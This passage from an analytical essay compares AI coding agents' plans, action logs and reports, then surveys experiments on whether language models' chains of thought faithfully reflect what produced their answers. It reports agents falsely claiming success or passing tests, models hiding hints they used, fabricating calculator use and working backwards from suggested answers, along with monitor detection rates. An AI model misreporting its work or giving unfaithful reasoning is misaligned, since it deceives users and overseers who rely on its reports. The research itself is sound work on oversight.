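At zero divergence, the log contains every planned step in the planned order. Any series of actions that the report shares with the plan must therefore also appear in the log in the same order. This means the report matches the log at least as well as it matches the plan, so repair, as the researchers calculated it, cannot be positive. The median for these sessions could only have been zero or negative, but the researchers took the negative median they found as a sign that the reports tracked the work.

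As divergence rises, so does the highest possible repair score. Each planned step missing from the log can cost the report at most one match, which gives a ceiling:

Repair ≤ divergence × steps in the plan / claims in the report

The agent with the settings file is exactly at this ceiling, since 0.33 × 3/2 = 0.5. Keeping its plan and report the same and changing only the log gives the following scores:

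| Log | Divergence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| read, write, execute | 0 | 0 |
| read, read, write, network | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| read, read, network | 0.67 | 1 |

Repair goes from 0 to 1 although the report is word for word the same in every row. This is because the work has moved away from both the plan and the report, not because anything has moved closer to the plan.

The last row would still be a bad report, and an agent that wrote it would be doing what Suchman described. But a report with no connection to the session would have the same ceiling. Researchers could measure this by pairing each session with another session's report and recalculating the correlation. If the swapped reports gave 0.2, the real 0.55 would be good evidence of tidying, but if they gave 0.5, there would be little left for tidying to explain. The preprint doesn't include this comparison.

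Long plans or short reports might have produced the relationship, so the researchers adjusted for the lengths of all three records, and 95 per cent of the estimated effect remained. This addresses the concern about length but does not remove the ceiling, which is zero when divergence is zero, however long the records are.

The sorting into types may also have contributed. A program sorted the agent's actions by the tool used, but sorted plans and reports by their wording. Suppose its word lists had no entry for "fix", and an agent planned to fix a bug and run the tests, did both, and reported both. The program would label the plan and the report "other, execute" and the log "write, execute". Divergence and repair would each be 0.5, when both should be zero. Such errors raise the two measures together. The hand checks covered the extraction of planned steps and the judging of claims, but not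 this sorting, so nobody knows how common these errors were.

The correlation is therefore weak evidence for Suchman's claim. The figures for omission and abandoned steps don't depend on the repair index, and they support her more modest observation that agents' plans and reports both leave out most of the work.

### The judge that failed its check

The researchers first used simple rules, such as looking for a file name in the log, to decide whether a claim matched an action. A language model classified the remaining claims, about half of the total. The researchers compared its labels with a person's on 99 claims. The model labelled 67 per cent of them as supported by the log, and the person 36 per cent. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

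Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true. They kept the omission figure, reasoning that a lenient judge overcounts the actions that reports mention, so the true share mentioned is, if anything, below 9 per cent. The repair index does not use the verdicts.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar leniency in five language models that judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The raters in the choice blindness experiment had the same difficulty with confident explanations.

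The database was a better check, because Advani could look up whether a refund existed. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks. The rate was only 3 per cent in failed telephone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the fault was gone.

### Claims that a log can and cannot settle

Some false claims are easy to detect. One agent in the September preprint reported that all tests had passed, but every command in its log was a text search.

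Comparing the types of action in a report and a log can miss some discrepancies. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to a different copy of the project from the one the developer was waiting on. A comparison by type would have given the report a good score because both it and the log included a merge, a test and a delivery.

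Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from the same collection with the full records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 per cent). In a separate set of 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after developers challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. The researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 claims because even the full records did not show what state the program was in at the time.

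Studies that depend on developers' complaints miss false reports that the developers believed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found inaccurate reporting in 23 per cent of 16,118 episodes in which a developer had objected. That share grew over time, while such episodes became rarer overall.

### One kind of work, and only sessions with plans

All the sessions in the September preprint concern programming, and 83 per cent used one product, Claude Code. The researchers looked for other kinds of work to compare, but one collection they considered included agents' clicks and nothing the agents had written.

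Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, covered tasks other than coding, including web browsing and simulated household tasks. They counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out every step that could be checked, in order. Depending on the model, agents followed between 12 and 45 per cent of their plans in three of the four sets of tasks, and between 42 and 68 per cent in the fourth. Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones, though an all-or-nothing standard would produce some of that difference by itself. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete 51 per cent of three-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans.

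The preprint's results on plans also exclude more than half of the logged sessions, because the researchers could not recover a stated plan from them. Agents may be more likely to write plans for long or difficult jobs, in which case the 28 per cent rate of abandoned steps would apply only to those jobs, not to agents' work in general. Suchman was at least as interested in unplanned action, so the excluded sessions would have been some of the most relevant to her.

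### Changing the plan

An action log can show which actions a report leaves out, whether the agent took the steps in the stated order, and whether it did some of the things it claimed. But the log can't show whether the plan caused the actions, because an agent trained on many thousands of repairs may read, edit and test code regardless of the plan it wrote, like a man who buys the same three things every week without looking at his list. If the plan listed those steps, it would match the log even though the agent hadn't used it.

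In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plans they gave to software-repair agents built on four language models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the fault and check the fix. In other runs, they removed the plan, cut a step, added one, changed the order of the steps or repeated the plan every five actions. The study included 21,120 runs in all.

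Without a plan, the agents using one model, Devstral-small, still mostly worked through the standard steps, so a match between their logs and the plan would have been poor evidence that they were following it. But all four models repaired fewer faults without the plan. When the researchers removed only the step of reproducing the fault from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini took that step less consistently than they had with no plan at all, so the content of the plan had affected what they did.

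The researchers supplied these plans. When an agent writes its own plan, the same model, given the same task, produces both the plan and the actions, so the two could agree even if the plan had no influence on the actions.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had an agent in a simulated household write a plan and then act. They then replayed the same actions to the model with the plan deleted from the history, and compared the model's internal state before each action with its state when the plan was there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.45 before the first action after the plan and 0.11 before the second, where 0 means no difference. For Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

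The shrinking difference does not establish that Llama stopped using its plan. The agent's remarks about each action stayed in the replayed history and could repeat parts of the plan, and deleting the plan also shortened the history. Mehta and Datta also discarded the model's output during the replay, so they measured an effect on its internal state, not on its next actions. To measure the effect on actions, an experimenter has to alter the agent's own text and let the agent continue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that editing agents' written reasoning in a simple grid world strongly changed which actions they preferred.

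## Experiments on whether language models' written reasoning produces their answers

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it names the factors that produced the answer. Editing the chain of thought can show that it affects what the model does next, but not whether it leaves out something else that mattered. To find omissions, researchers plant a factor that changes the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

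### Planting a hint

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a statement that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, they treat the hint as having influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Suppose a hint changes the answers to 40 out of 200 questions, and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40. The faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 160 questions don't count because the hint had no effect on their answers to acknowledge.

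Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed suggested answers to an expert, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern. Models' answers shifted towards the suggestion or the pattern, but their chains of thought didn't mention it, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the stockings.

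In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test, with six types of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not omitting hints just to be brief.

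Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and two automatic methods judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One method used a Claude model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words such as "professor", and had three other models judge the text only if it found none.

| What the hint told the model | Claude judge | Word search first |
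|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth type of hint moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and Young left it out of this comparison because it added no text.

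The two methods disagree most about the professor. A chain of thought that begins "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and then gives arguments for B would pass the word search, but the Claude judge might well fail it. A model can mention a factor without naming it as a reason, and a single faithfulness rate may not show whether the researchers measured mentions or stated reasons.

As judged by Claude, individual models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge counted more statements as acknowledgements. These differences make the rates hard to compare, but both studies found that R1 often didn't mention a hint that had changed its answer.

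A simple keyword count found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users see. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the acknowledgements. Final answers may also just be more selective, like the coding agents' reports to developers.

### What a missing hint proves

A model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. If it switches at random from the right answer to one of the three wrong ones, it will pick the hinted option about one time in three. The test would then count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

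A hint that changed the model's answer could have done so in two ways, and the test gives both the same score. The hint might have led the model to write an argument for B, which then produced the answer B. In that case, the argument would be a real cause of the answer, although it omits the hint that prompted it. Or the hint might have determined the answer directly, so that the model would have chosen B whatever argument it wrote.

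The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets Turpin's results as ruling out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. This interpretation depends on the chains of thought being roughly the same with and without the biasing feature. Neither set mentioned the feature, but their arguments could still have differed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the question, and can mention the hint without having been influenced by it. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. It doesn't apply to the cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) where reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

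### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of it from "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

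The researchers found that Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, since the model had memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

They then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model did use the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, but the traced computation contains no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a separate process.

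An expert who gives the textbook procedure in an interview may be doing something similar. For example, a market trader who has added prices in her head for thirty years might add £36 and £59 by adding £36 and £60, then subtracting £1. When a knowledge engineer asks how she adds, she might describe carrying the 1, because she learned at school to explain addition that way.

We can't tell which method she used from her correct totals, just as we couldn't identify the program from the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but we might be able to tell from her mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, while someone who combines a rough total with an exact last digit could easily get 105 if the rough total is too high.

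The trader may have carried digits when she was learning to add, so her answer could be a true account of how she once did it. The model may never have gone through such a stage. Its training rewarded correct text predictions and produced the two paths.

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation, they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the copy they traced doesn't perfectly match the model. They therefore checked some of the copy's features by changing them in the model itself. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

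### Written before the answer

The model had already answered 95 when it described carrying the 1, so that description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, however, comes before the answer. A language model produces text a small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text so far, including its own. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words are part of the input to its answer.

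Unlike an interviewed expert's account, written reasoning can be a cause of the answer, even when it is very incomplete, as the shopping list was. The country vet had already made his diagnoses when he described them to the engineer, so his account played no part in them. A chain of thought is more like the 315 that someone writes down while multiplying 17 by 45 on paper. Her working leaves a good deal out, but if she had written 325 by mistake, she would probably have got the wrong product.

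Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not work as it appears to. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched a real computation of the square root of 64. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

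In the third example, the researchers gave the model the same cosine as part of a longer problem and told it that someone had got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. A reader would think the model had found the cosine first and used it to get the final answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at those instead.

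### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can directly test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning. In *Measuring faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, it probably did not need that half to reach the answer. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little for others.

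Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for what separates these tasks. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

Suppose a model is adding the cost of three £2 pens and a £4 book. After it writes that the pens cost £6, the experimenter changes this to £9. The model might continue with 9 + 4 = 13 and get the answer wrong. It might explicitly correct the mistake. Or it might write 6 + 4 = 10 without mentioning the £9.

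For Google's small model Gemma-2-9B, the share of edits that led to a wrong answer rose as its accuracy on the tasks fell:

| Tasks | Accuracy before editing | Wrong answers after editing |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of edit might have explained the difference, because most edits to the school mathematics changed a number or an operation, whereas the edits to the other tasks changed a statement. Jia and Mu tested this by swapping the types of edit. Edited statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of cases on the school mathematics, while edited numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu concluded that the task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the type of edit.

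A wrong answer after an edit is fairly good evidence that the reasoning mattered, though some of those answers may have been wrong for another reason. Two human annotators checked one group of hard-task cases in which, according to simple rules, the model had followed the error. They judged that it had ignored the edit in 40 per cent of them.

A right answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either corrected the error or ignored it. A model that corrects £9 to £6 has evidently read the step, and its answer may depend on the rest of its reasoning. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate the corrected errors from the ignored ones, but the result depended heavily on the instructions they gave it. Across four versions of the instructions, it classed between 4 and 89 per cent of the right answers as ignoring the edit. This matters for reasoning models, which often check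 their own work. One that Jia and Mu tested took up fewer of the errors, but this alone does not show that it made less use of what it had written.

### Changing a step inside the model

Editing a model's written reasoning also changes the text the model sees, and the model might react to the inconsistency. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by keeping the text unchanged and changing the model's internal state at the point where it had written that text.

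The researchers use puzzles about made-up names. For example, Blim's keeper is Torv, Torv's cousin is Drask, and Nole's cousin is Pesk. When asked for the cousin of Blim's keeper, the model writes "Torv" as its first step and then answers "Drask". The researchers also run a version in which Blim's keeper is Nole, record the model's internal state as it writes "Nole", and copy that state into the original run at the point where the model writes "Torv". If the model uses this step, it should now answer "Pesk". This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because merely disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce "Pesk".

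For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers copied the state into a random place instead. Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted name in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps.

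The gap could also mean that their method understates it. They copied the state at one layer of the network at a time, and the model may also carry information about a written name through other layers. Either way, most of the steps mattered to the answer.

Their results on difficulty differ from those of Jia and Mu. Qwen3-4B relied on its stated steps about equally in short and long puzzles. In a smaller version of the model, the effect of changing a step fell from 68 per cent in two-step puzzles to 30 per cent in six-step puzzles. The two studies used different tasks and measures of difficulty, so models may not generally rely more on their reasoning as problems get harder.

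Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts in a chain of thought as when it answers without one. They found that overlap was not a reliable sign that the shared concepts produced the answer. To test this, they had to remove the concepts and measure how much less probable the answer became.

### Problems too hard to do without writing

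A model can read "the answer is A" and choose A without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that this made the early hint experiments a poor guide to more complicated behaviour. METR made the hints harder to understand in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

One hint was an email exchange about a puzzle in which a donkey bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The second email gave the target answer as the solution plus 4. A model had to work out that the pasta was originally 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

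METR measured how well each model could use a hint when it had to answer immediately. It paired the hints with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose whole-number answers were hard to guess. If the model got a problem right with the hint, it had almost certainly used it.

They examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the hint without writing out some reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly leave out both the main steps and any mention of the hint. This standard is more lenient than Chen's. A model that wrote that it had multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, and then added 7, would pass because it wrote out the steps from the hint to the answer, even though it gave a false account of where they came from. Under the stricter standard of acknowledging the hint, the models were unreliable even when the hints were complex.

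The lenient standard is more useful for judging how the model reached its answer, and the stricter one for judging whether it is honest about its sources. METR's result is good evidence that models write down the steps they need to write down. It doesn't show that every written step was necessary, because the researchers did not edit the steps. They also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the hints, and this may have made the models more likely to mention them.

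METR also had a language model read each chain of thought, without seeing the hint, and decide whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a hint and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of those that did not. The detection rate was still about 99 per cent for the easiest hints, which often went unacknowledged in the chains of thought. An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can therefore still reveal a good deal about that reasoning.

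These rates would be less impressive if the behaviour were rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a hint, the detector would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 others, so someone would have to check nearly 400 runs to find the 10.

Results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

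### Links to Suchman and Forsythe

The conclusions about hints and edited reasoning are based on comparisons of models' answers and internal states, so they do not depend on whether Suchman and Forsythe were right about people. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, for example, cite neither of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, however, draw on Suchman in their study of coding agents. They point out that the planning programs in the original dispute wrote no reports, so neither side could compare a program's plan with its own later account. They leave open whether agents' reports resemble their plans because training favours a coherent story, because agents start their summaries from the plan, or for some other reason.

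In the editing experiments, researchers change a stated account and observe what happens next, a kind of test that Suchman's theoretical chapters lacked. This shows whether the written reasoning produces the answer for a particular model and task, but it doesn't address the omissions that concerned Forsythe. The hint experiments test for omissions, but only of hints that researchers have planted. A chain of thought could therefore get a perfect score while leaving out a factor that nobody had thought to vary, like the udder checks in the vet's case.
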